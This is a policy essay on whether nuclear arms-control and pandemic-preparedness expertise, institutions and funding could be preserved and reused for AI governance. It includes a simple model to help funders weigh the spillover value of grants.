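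Exercises are rarer still. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, held two exercises on AI security incidents with companies in 2024, but these built on its cyber work rather than on public health. After the Ebola outbreak, Shuaib and colleagues recommended testing emergency centres in exercises and in other kinds of emergency. Adding a cyberattack scenario to exercises that health ministries already run would cost little.

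### Resilience and pandemic budgets

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and should become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want society to depend on making the models safe or keeping them from people who would misuse them. Bernardi and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controls on AI models would become less effective as training got cheaper and more developers released powerful systems without safeguards.

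*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a fuller account of resilience, defining it as acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Their examples include early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and support for a free press. This definition is so broad that it is hard to say how neglected resilience is. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". In October 2025 the foundation had announced a commitment of the same size that also covered medical research, so the amount for resilience alone may be much smaller. Private money will also pay for backup controls in a public water plant only if somebody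 decides to spend it there.

A pandemic budget buys more of this resilience against some threats than others. Suppose a health ministry spends $70 million on vaccines, laboratories and surveillance and $30 million on emergency centres, logistics and staff. If somebody used AI to help make a dangerous virus, nearly all of the $100 million would be useful, because laboratories can identify a virus and hospitals can treat patients whoever designed it. Existing vaccines might fail against a new design, though, so developing new ones quickly would matter more than the stockpile. In the blackout, only the $30 million would help much, and only with relief work. A funder mainly worried about blackouts would do better to pay for generators and for staff who can run a water plant by hand, and one mainly worried about protecting a free press would gain almost nothing from pandemic spending.

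Kapoor and Narayanan note the long-standing argument that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics, and would be glad if fear of AI misuse made the problem more urgent. They also think that defences against existing bioterrorism would work against terrorists who use AI. But they consider it "highly counterproductive" to relabel existing risks as AI risks and prioritise AI-specific measures.

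## How much of the capacity is still there?

Some of the nuclear and pandemic capacity that could help govern AI has disappeared since 2021, but the losses are uneven. The international inspectorates still have most of their staff but struggle to pay their bills. The WHO, American arms control diplomacy and private funding for nuclear policy have all shrunk considerably.

### The MacArthur Foundation leaves

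The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, began funding work on international security in 1984. Some of its early grants helped create the American programme that secured nuclear weapons and material in the former Soviet Union. In 2015 the foundation set the much more ambitious goal of ending the production of material usable in nuclear weapons and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. It gave $104 million to 87 organisations from 2014, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*.

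In February 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would leave the field. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the programme, said they "did not see a line of sight" to the goal in the time available. That is easy to believe, since the United States had abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and no country was close to giving up its stockpile. The Arms Control Association was puzzled that the foundation did not pick a goal it could reach. The association had a stake in the foundation's decision, because MacArthur supplied $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget.

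MacArthur ended its nuclear grants in 2023 with a final $30 million spread over three years. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that 28 organisations shared the first $21.3 million. The largest share, $9.2 million, went to groups that maintain nuclear dialogues, the kind of working relationship the argument from habit depends on. One organisation proposed putting its last grant into an endowment so that a nuclear policy fellowship could continue permanently.

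### How large the gap was

Estimates differ widely on how much funding the field lost when MacArthur left. People often say that private funding fell from about $50 million a year to $30 million. But Alexandra Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected a gap of only about $5 million a year. Toma led the Peace and Security Funders Group, whose database is the main source of figures on this giving. The two estimates differ mostly in whether they assume a new donor would arrive.

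| Estimate | Yearly total before | MacArthur's part | New money | Yearly total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often repeated | About $50 million | About $20 million | None | About $30 million |
| Toma, June 2022 | $47 million | $15 million | $10 million | $42 million |
| Toma's figures without the new money | $47 million | $15 million | None | $32 million |

Even the disagreement about MacArthur's part may come mostly from dividing $104 million by different numbers of years. Over the seven years from 2014 to 2020, it averages about $15 million a year, and over five years it averages about $21 million.

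The new $10 million was supposed to come through Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Longview was relying on the Future Fund, a charity funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in November 2022, five months after Toma's estimate, and Longview had only about $500,000 for nuclear policy grants in 2023. The real gap was therefore probably closer to $15 million than $5 million, or about a third of the field's private money. None of these figures covers 2024 to 2026, so they are a poor guide to whether other donors have since filled the gap.

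Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". But losing a third of the money need not mean losing a third of the useful expertise. Toma also thought that some funders kept weak organisations alive out of habit and that a few groups would do better to merge or close. The Arms Control Association, which stood to lose a quarter of its budget, was still publishing its monthly journal in December 2026. Federal money was no substitute, since by April 2025 the Trump administration was withdrawing grants from outside researchers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?*.

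### Fewer arms control diplomats

President Kennedy created a separate US arms control agency in 1961. The Clinton administration merged it into the State Department in 1999, and later administrations rearranged the bureaus that inherited its work. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced another reorganization, which combined the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus under one assistant secretary instead of two (Kimball, 2025, *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*). Rubio also planned to cut the department's staff in the United States by 15 per cent, arguing that a "bloated bureaucracy" was stifling innovation and wasting scarce resources.

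Critics of the merger thought it would leave fewer senior officials with time for nuclear problems. Schwartz and Wier (2025), two former officials who had worked on nonproliferation, disagreed in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration’s Plans*. They pointed out that both bureaus had offices for biological weapons and for multilateral nuclear affairs, a division that was hard to explain to foreigners. They thought the real obstacle to arms control was Russia and China's lack of interest. They also liked the plan to put a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, covering AI among other technologies, under the same undersecretary as arms control. If the department staffs the arms control and emerging threats bureaus well, an arms control specialist could move to AI work without leaving the department.

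Schwartz and Wier added that staffing and money would matter much more than the merger, and they worried about the planned job cuts. On 11 July 2025 the department dismissed more than 1,100 civil servants and nearly 250 diplomats. The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Laureates Agree* (2025) reports that the whole Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team lost their jobs. Mark Goodman, who had retired that February after thirty years in nuclear policy, wrote in The Steady State's *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025) that the department gave no reason for closing its multilateral disarmament office. He warned that UN disarmament meetings would continue, but nobody with enough experience would be left to guide the American side.

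These teams were small, and the department can still call on nuclear specialists elsewhere in government. But an international agreement on AI would need people who can draft a text that many governments will accept, and the department has dismissed some of the few Americans who had done this for weapons agreements.

Some of the decline began long before the current administration. The Atlantic Council (2026) partly blames arms control experts for tying their proposals to complete disarmament and so losing touch with governments' security concerns. It concludes that much of their practical knowledge of negotiation and verification "has vanished". Arms Control Today's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) similarly counts an agency, "pre-negotiation capacity", trained people, routines and professional relationships among the losses. These are nearly the same assets that supporters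 hope to reuse for AI.

### Inspectors with nothing to inspect

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases, but the two governments paused them in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. An American who joined the inspection force in 2021 could therefore have served almost five years without carrying out a New START inspection. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had already ended in 2019.

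President Trump called New START a badly negotiated deal and said nuclear experts should work on a modern replacement. Kroenig and Marine (2026) make a serious argument for a different kind of treaty in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*. They expect China to have 1,500 warheads by 2035 and think two-country agreements no longer fit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called it foolish to refuse a replacement with Russia just because there was no deal with China. One of its directors noted that the two presidents could still respect New START's limits and resume inspections.

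Either course would need trained people, and a treaty with China would probably need more of them, because China has never let foreign inspectors check its nuclear arsenal. Arms Control Today reported on 1 December that China, Russia and the United States are to discuss nuclear risk reduction, so demand for negotiators may return before the last experienced ones retire.

### Unpaid bills in Vienna and The Hague

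The IAEA still has about 800 inspectors, who carry out almost 3,000 field checks each year, according to The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. The United States and China are together due to pay 45 per cent of the agency's budget, and both have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 the director general told the board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not yet paid for the year, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

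The IAEA has had similar funding scares before. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reported one in September 2023, when members owed more than €200 million. The director general compared it with another in 1995. Governments have so far paid in time to keep the agency running. Members that fall more than two years behind lose their vote, which discourages outright default but does not stop them from paying ten months late.

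The slower problem is that the agency's large donors have long resisted budget increases, sometimes even to match inflation. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, a frozen budget loses about a quarter of its buying power in ten years. Governments make up some of the difference with voluntary payments for work they particularly want. An agency in this position can keep inspecting reactors but has few people to spare for a trial inspection of a data centre.

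The OPCW is in worse shape. In November its new director general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). By mid-October the United States had paid only about 20 per cent of its 2026 contribution, according to a Washington Post report relayed by ПРАЙМ (*США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP*, 2026). Dallafior told staff that the organisation would pause operations in December.

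The pause may interrupt work in Syria that the OPCW spent a decade preparing for and may not have the money to finish. Its experts confirmed the discovery of dozens of hidden chemical weapons there in May and began supervising their destruction in August. By late September, Syrian teams had destroyed just over half, according to a letter from 19 specialists reproduced in *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026).

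The administration's general reason for withholding money is bargaining power. Its May 2025 budget outline proposed pausing most payments to international organisations to "preserve maximum negotiating leverage", Kimball reports. The administration asked Congress for about $1 billion in core funding for 25 organisations in 2026, compared with $4 billion for 74 in 2024, according to CGD, a Washington think tank. In January 2026 it announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. It argued that taxpayers had got "little return", according to a statement quoted in Devex's *Making sense of the US withdrawal from 66 international organizations*.

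This reasoning applies poorly to the verification agencies. The State Department itself has described the affected agencies as directly advancing American security, according to Stricker's *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026). In 2025 the administration had planned to pay the IAEA and the OPCW everything it still owed them, but nothing more towards the UN's regular budget. Congress has been more generous than the White House and rejected major cuts to diplomacy in its 2026 spending agreement, according to USGLC's *Congress Reaches Agreement on FY26 International Affairs Spending* (2026). But the OPCW cannot pay inspectors with the money Congress approved until the administration sends it.

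### The WHO and American health agencies

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. He accused the organisation of mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform and charging the United States far more than China. Public-health experts warned that American officials would hear about foreign outbreaks later and have less say in how the WHO handled them.

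The United States had been the WHO's largest donor. The organisation cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, even though the remaining members agreed to raise their dues. In November 2025 it expected to lose about a quarter of its posts by mid-2026. The count of posts does not show how many outbreak specialists were among them, but cuts this large probably included some.

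American health agencies shrank at the same time. In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced plans to cut the health department from 82,000 employees to 62,000, with about 2,400 of the cuts at the CDC. Kennedy called the department inefficient and said the CDC would concentrate on epidemics again. The administration also closed USAID, the foreign aid agency that had paid for a good deal of outbreak work abroad.

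That October, the health department sent dismissal notices to about 1,300 CDC employees and withdrew roughly 700 of them within days, blaming an error. Members of the Epidemic Intelligence Service were among those who got their jobs back, but young doctors now have a reason to choose a hospital job over the service.

### Why experts are slow to replace

A government that regrets these cuts can restore a budget in one vote, but restoring the expertise takes longer, partly because much of it cannot be fully written down. For a 1995 article, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories and found that much of their work depended on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practising beside someone who already has it. Newcomers needed years of this practice before their colleagues trusted their judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi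 argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb.

The United States later lost some nuclear knowledge of this kind by accident. It stopped making a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, around 1990. When it needed more a decade later, most of the people who had made it were gone and few records remained. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process, but the material came out wrong. They discovered that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential. Modern suppliers had removed it, and the original workers had never known it mattered.

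Inspectors and negotiators rely on tacit knowledge too. An experienced inspector notices when a plant manager is steering the group away from a corridor, and an experienced negotiator can tell a real objection from an opening bid. Reading about such moments in a manual doesn't teach people to recognise them. The comparison with weapons design has limits, because new inspectors can also practise at ordinary plants. Lost expertise can usually be rebuilt, as it was when engineers relearned how to make Fogbank, but rebuilding it may take longer than governments have before transformative AI arrives.

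A simple calculation shows how quickly a field can run down. Suppose 8 per cent of its experts leave each year and nobody hires replacements. The share remaining after t years is:

share remaining = 0.92^t

| Years without hiring | Experts left out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92 |
| 5 | 66 |
| 8.3 | 50 |
| 10 | 43 |
| 20 | 19 |

The 8 per cent is only an illustration, and real losses are less steady. The State Department lost its entire multilateral nuclear team in a day. The IAEA may replace around 14 per cent of its professional staff each year because of its seven-year limit. It still functions well because it keeps hiring, and newcomers work beside people who know the job. If it froze hiring and everyone left on schedule, half of these staff would be gone in three and a half years.

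A pause in hiring also does damage that later recruitment cannot quickly repair. After five years without recruits, a field of 100 experts would have 66. Hiring 34 graduates would restore its size, but the graduates would need perhaps ten years to become as useful as the people who had left. Meanwhile, the 66 remaining experts would have to train them as well as do their own work.

### Where the experts go

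Experts who leave nuclear policy may still contribute to AI governance. A dismissed arms control negotiator might join an AI safety institute, for example, and moving people between fields is the kind of transfer with the best historical record. If enough experts moved this way, the decline of the old institutions would be much less worrying for AI, but the concern about nuclear war would remain just as serious.

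Some people have moved into AI governance, including several of the nuclear specialists who now write about an "IAEA for AI", but nobody seems to have counted them. In 2022, Toma listed as an open question whether experts would move to other fields. Dismissed diplomats may just as well have retired, become consultants or joined arms manufacturers. Trade and finance officials ran this year's AI talks with China, so the talks give little sign of a large movement.

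Even if many nuclear experts moved into AI governance, the field would get only a one-time gain. Suppose eight experts leave the nuclear field each year and two of them go into AI. AI governance gains two experienced people a year while the supply lasts, but if the nuclear field has stopped hiring, nobody is training their successors. The first to move would also become somewhat less useful over time as their contacts in Moscow, Beijing and Vienna retired. A survey of the roughly 1,350 people the State Department dismissed in July 2025 would be a cheap way to learn how many have gone into AI and how many would if offered a job.

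## Does the spillover justify continued funding?

Funders deciding whether to maintain nuclear and pandemic expertise for its value to AI governance can frame the decision as a short calculation. Most of the inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows which ones affect the answer.

### The calculation

Let a dollar spent directly on AI governance be worth 1. A dollar spent on nuclear or pandemic capacity is then worth:

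value = d + s − h, where s = p × u × r

- d is the good the dollar does against nuclear war or epidemics, on the same scale.
- s is the spillover to AI governance.
- p is the chance that AI governance draws on the capacity in time.
- u is the share of the capacity that AI governance could use.
- r is how much capacity the dollar preserves, divided by how much it would build from nothing.
- h is any harm from giving AI governance a bad template.

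If p is 0.3, u is 0.2 and r is 1, then s is 0.06, so the dollar does as much for AI governance as six cents spent on it directly. If the dollar preserves five times as much capacity as it could build, s rises to 0.30.

Assuming for now that h is zero, spillover changes the decision only when d lies between 1 − s and 1. Above that range, the older capacity is the better buy even without spillover, and below it, direct spending is better even with spillover. The range is 0.94 to 1 if r is 1, and 0.70 to 1 if r is 5. For a hundred proposals with d spread evenly from 0 to 2, spillover would change about three decisions if r is 1 and about fifteen if r is 5.

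Harm can outweigh the spillover. If the spillover s is 0.06 and the harm h is 0.10, the funder should turn down some programmes whose d is slightly above 1. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes one possible harm, an "IAEA for AI" that copies the IAEA's form without the physical measurements that make the IAEA's findings credible. A campaign for such an agency carries that risk, but a grant that keeps an inspector employed carries almost none.

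### Preserving and building anew

Suppose an inspector takes ten years to become an expert, and employing one costs $150,000 a year regardless of experience. Training an expert then costs $1.5 million. If AI governance will need an expert in two years, keeping a veteran until then costs $300,000, so r is 5. If the need is ten years away, keeping the veteran also costs $1.5 million, so r is only 1.

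But many veterans would stay without the grant. If four out of five would, the money preserves only a fifth as much expertise, and r falls from 5 back to 1. The comparison also overstates the value of preservation when time is short, because an AI funder who needed an expert in two years would pay for something quicker than ten years of training.

Fogbank, a warhead material that American engineers had to relearn how to make, provides a rare estimate of what rebuilding costs. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that production problems cost $69 million and that the first refurbished warhead was a year late. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the same findings as evidence of bad management rather than missing expertise. Even if lost expertise accounted for the full $69 million, keeping the old plant and its staff for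 the intervening decade would have saved money only if they cost less than about $7 million a year.

Small dialogues may be better value for money. Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* describes a $200,000 grant to Pacific Forum, a research institute, to resume the only two-way US–China dialogue on strategic nuclear issues when it was close to collapse for lack of money. Finding new participants and winning their trust would probably have cost several times as much. But this is the funder's account of its own grant, and another donor might have stepped in.

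### Where the guesses come from

Forecasts give a rough idea of p. In October 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 20 per cent chance that the United States and China would both be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030 (Metaculus, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*). By August 2025, the estimate had fallen to 16 per cent (Metaculus, *Forecasting AI Futures*). Both estimates predate this year's agreement on an incident channel.

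Forecasters thought an agency more likely than a treaty. Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) stood at 50 per cent in December 2024 for such a body before 2030, with a range of 20 to 65 per cent. An agency could exist without both great powers, but it might hire nobody from the nuclear field. A national AI safety institute could hire inspectors without any treaty. So none of these forecasts is an estimate of p itself.

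An accident could raise p suddenly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports its survey of 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035. More than 80 per cent expected governance to be fragmented, but more than 70 per cent thought a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make it more coherent. There is some demand already. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) covers proposals from an unofficial dialogue that helps inform talks between the two governments.

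The evidence is mixed on how useful trained inspectors would be for governing AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now but labour-intensive, which makes trained inspectors more useful. They would be much less useful for judging whether a model is dangerous, because there is no agreed test.

Better evidence would be fairly cheap to collect:

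- For p, somebody could count how many employees of AI safety institutes came from nuclear or pandemic work.
- For u, a mixed team of retired inspectors and chip engineers could inspect a willing company's data centre and record who did which tasks. Krawec's list of 24 IAEA tools would also help if somebody added how much staff time each one takes.
- For r, funders could compare teams that narrowly won a grant with teams that narrowly missed. If the losing teams are still together two years later, the grants preserved little.

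A suitable set of applicants exists. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of foundations, chose 12 projects from nearly 500 applications, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). No comparable study would settle d, because nobody can observe a war that a grant prevented.

### Five kinds of spending

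The figures below are illustrative guesses. In all of them, p is 0.1, lower than before, because a grant supports particular people or equipment and AI governance would need only some of them.

| Spending | u | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaining verification specialists who would otherwise leave | 0.2 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Cross-training specialists in AI | 0.05 (added by the training) | 188 | 0.94 |
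| Maintaining an official hotline | 0.3 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Stockpiling vaccines | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| General advocacy | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Cross-training stands out because it is cheap. If a course costs $8,000 and the specialist's experience would cost $1.5 million to build, each dollar of training covers about $188 worth of experience. The training is then worth nearly as much as direct spending if it makes just 5 per cent more of that experience usable for AI. But the result depends heavily on p, the share of trainees who ever work on AI governance. If that share is one in a hundred, s falls below 0.1. The result also depends on somebody else continuing to pay the specialists' salaries.

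The case for funding an official hotline is weak because governments will probably maintain it anyway, and there is no public sign that Washington and Beijing used their older channels to set up their AI channel. Unofficial channels are more fragile, so a grant may do more to preserve one.

The lives that a vaccine stockpile saves belong in d, since vaccines don't help govern AI. Advocates have skills that carry over to AI work, but AI organisations can hire communications staff without a nuclear background. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) lists $500,000 for ReThink Media to develop narratives and communications on nuclear policy. The same money would cross-train about 60 specialists at $8,000 each.

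### Programmes that build the bridge

The clearest example of cross-training is the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator, a course that began this year. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, gave the Institute for Security and Technology $400,000 for it. Participants keep their jobs. They spend five days in the San Francisco Bay Area learning from AI developers, attend monthly online seminars and work in small groups on policy tools, according to the institute's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026).

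The grant lasts 24 months and is meant to train 25 to 30 people a year, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*. If the grant covers all the costs, the training costs between $6,700 and $8,000 a person.

More than 100 people applied for the first course and 26 got in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) describes participants who manage secure communication lines at the State Department's risk reduction centre, develop technology for verifying future arms agreements, and help set ethical rules for using AI in IAEA safeguards. An AI agreement might need people with this experience.

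The course ends this month, and the institute does not seem to have published any results. The course teaches nuclear specialists how AI will affect nuclear weapons, which is a narrower subject than AI governance. The participants may all return to nuclear work better informed, which would raise d and leave s near zero. In a year or two, the institute could ask them whether they have worked on AI testing, inspections or the US–China channel.

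Other efforts to link the fields have produced meetings and papers, but no evidence of people changing fields. The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* records a meeting where 30 outside speakers and experts advised the safeguards department on AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* lists AI policy memos by the federation's fellows, including one on assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command.

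Training new specialists costs far more. The US government is spending $25 million over five years on nuclear research and training at nine universities, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 01*. One year of that funding would run the accelerator for 25 years, but without such training programmes the accelerator would eventually run out of people to train.

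### Keeping an option open

Nobody knows which institutions AI will need. Researchers have proposed seven models, and governments are using several forums at once. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists meetings of the G7, the UN and its telecoms agency within about six weeks this summer, while China prepared two meetings of its own.

Suppose a verification team costs $1 million a year, and its funder will learn in two years whether governments want AI inspections. There is a 20 per cent chance that they will want them. If they do, the team will be worth $20 million after its later costs, but only if it still exists.

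| Plan | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Close the team now | $0 |
| Commit to ten years regardless | −$4.4 million |
| Keep it for two years, then close it if governments say no | +$2 million |

The last plan costs $2 million and has a 20 per cent chance of gaining $20 million. The ten-year commitment has the same chance of success but an 80 per cent chance of wasting another $8 million.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) compares two ways economists measure the advantage of waiting. Real option value is the gain from waiting and deciding later, compared with the best decision the funder could make now. Here it is $2 million, since the best immediate choice is to close the team. Quasi-option value is the gain from learning, given that the funder has decided to wait. Here it is $4 million, because a funder who kept the team for two years and learned nothing would do best to close it, at a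 loss of $2 million.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delaying a decision gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved. A funder should therefore state what news it is waiting for, such as the outcome of the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, and set a date for deciding. The option saves money by letting the funder stop, but the funder should not add option value to s, because p already includes the chance that AI governance will need the team.

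With this much uncertainty, the best skills to keep are those that several kinds of institution could use. Experience negotiating access to secret sites would help with an inspectorate, a licensing system or a treaty between two countries, while experience measuring plutonium would help with none of them. A small group with varied skills would therefore keep the useful ones available for less money than a whole inspectorate, provided it is large enough to train successors.

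### The same calculation for three funders

For a donor who cares only about AI, d is close to zero, apart from the chance that preventing a nuclear war would help AI go well, so spillover alone has to exceed 1. With p at 0.3 and u at 0.2, each dollar of upkeep would have to preserve almost 17 times as much capacity as it could build. General upkeep is very unlikely to do that. This donor should consider cross-training, trial inspections and hiring experienced people. They should pay for upkeep only in the rare cases where a small sum would save a useful team or dialogue that nobody else will support, and where the team could be ready in time.

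A donor who cares about all catastrophic risks can count d in full. According to one adviser, there are plenty of good nuclear proposals to fund. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the consortium awarded $5.4 million from more than $68 million in promising proposals. The donor can therefore be selective, but this doesn't show that the next nuclear grant would do more good than the next AI grant.

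The consortium asks applicants to show how their work could plausibly lower nuclear risk, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026). That is a sensible main test, and spillover should be a tie-breaker. The consortium's first grants included an MIT study of how to detect nuclear warheads in orbit and a University of Wisconsin model of the effects of nuclear war. If the two projects were equally good at reducing nuclear risk, the MIT study would deserve preference because methods for checking sealed objects are more likely to help with governing AI.

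This donor also has to count any benefit that AI governance spending has for nuclear risk. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that interest in managing AI could revive stalled cooperation on nuclear risks. If a dollar spent on AI governance also did 0.1 units of good against nuclear war, a dollar spent on the older capacity would have to do more than 1.1 units of good instead of 1. That increase of 0.1 would more than cancel a spillover of 0.06.

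A government might not otherwise spend the money on AI governance. If it would instead fund something worth 0.4 on the same scale, a programme with a d of 0.5 deserves funding even with no spillover. The OPCW's budget shortfall is about €21 million. With s at 0.06, filling it would do as much for AI governance as spending roughly €1.2 million on it directly, a small benefit compared with the value of finding and destroying chemical weapons in Syria.

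A government can also raise p, while a private donor can only try to predict it. The United States already employs people who exchange urgent messages with Russia, and at least one of them has had AI training. Assigning some of them to the new channel with China would apply their skills to AI immediately and cost little more than their existing salaries.
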